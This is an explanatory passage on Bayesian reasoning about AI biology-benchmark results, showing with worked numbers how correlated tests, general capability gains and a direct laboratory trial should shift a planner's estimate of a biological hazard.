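Suppose three results each have a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, which raises an estimate from 20% to 35%. If they are three copies of the same signal, the combined ratio is still 1.3, and the estimate rises only to 24.5%. A planner whose threshold for acting is 25% should therefore act only if the results are independent.

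Most real cases lie in between, and the rule for them is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first result × ratio of the second, given the first

For example, two biology tests might each saturate in 78% of the worlds where the hazard is near and 60% of the others. Once the first has saturated, the second might also saturate in 95% of the worlds where the hazard is near and 93% of the others. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, and the two together have a ratio of 1.33.

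Scores on different biology tests probably tend to rise together. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher shows the leading models' scores rising on every biology test the group tracks. Someone who counts each of those tests as a separate warning will greatly overestimate the danger.

Whether results are independent also depends on the question. High scores in unrelated subjects are good evidence that a model has really improved, but much weaker evidence of a hazard. Suppose a planner thinks a large general improvement is 20% likely, and that the hazard is 30% likely with such an improvement and 20% likely without it. The hazard is then 22% likely overall. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of a large improvement, raise the probability of the improvement to 67% but that of the hazard only to 27%. More tests of the same kind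 could not raise the hazard's probability above 30%.

Direct evidence about the hazard has no such limit, and it can outweigh several benchmark results. The 2025 laboratory trial had a ratio of about 0.28 for the claim that AI triples a beginner's odds of success. A planner would need about five independent benchmark results, each with a ratio of 1.3, to cancel that result.
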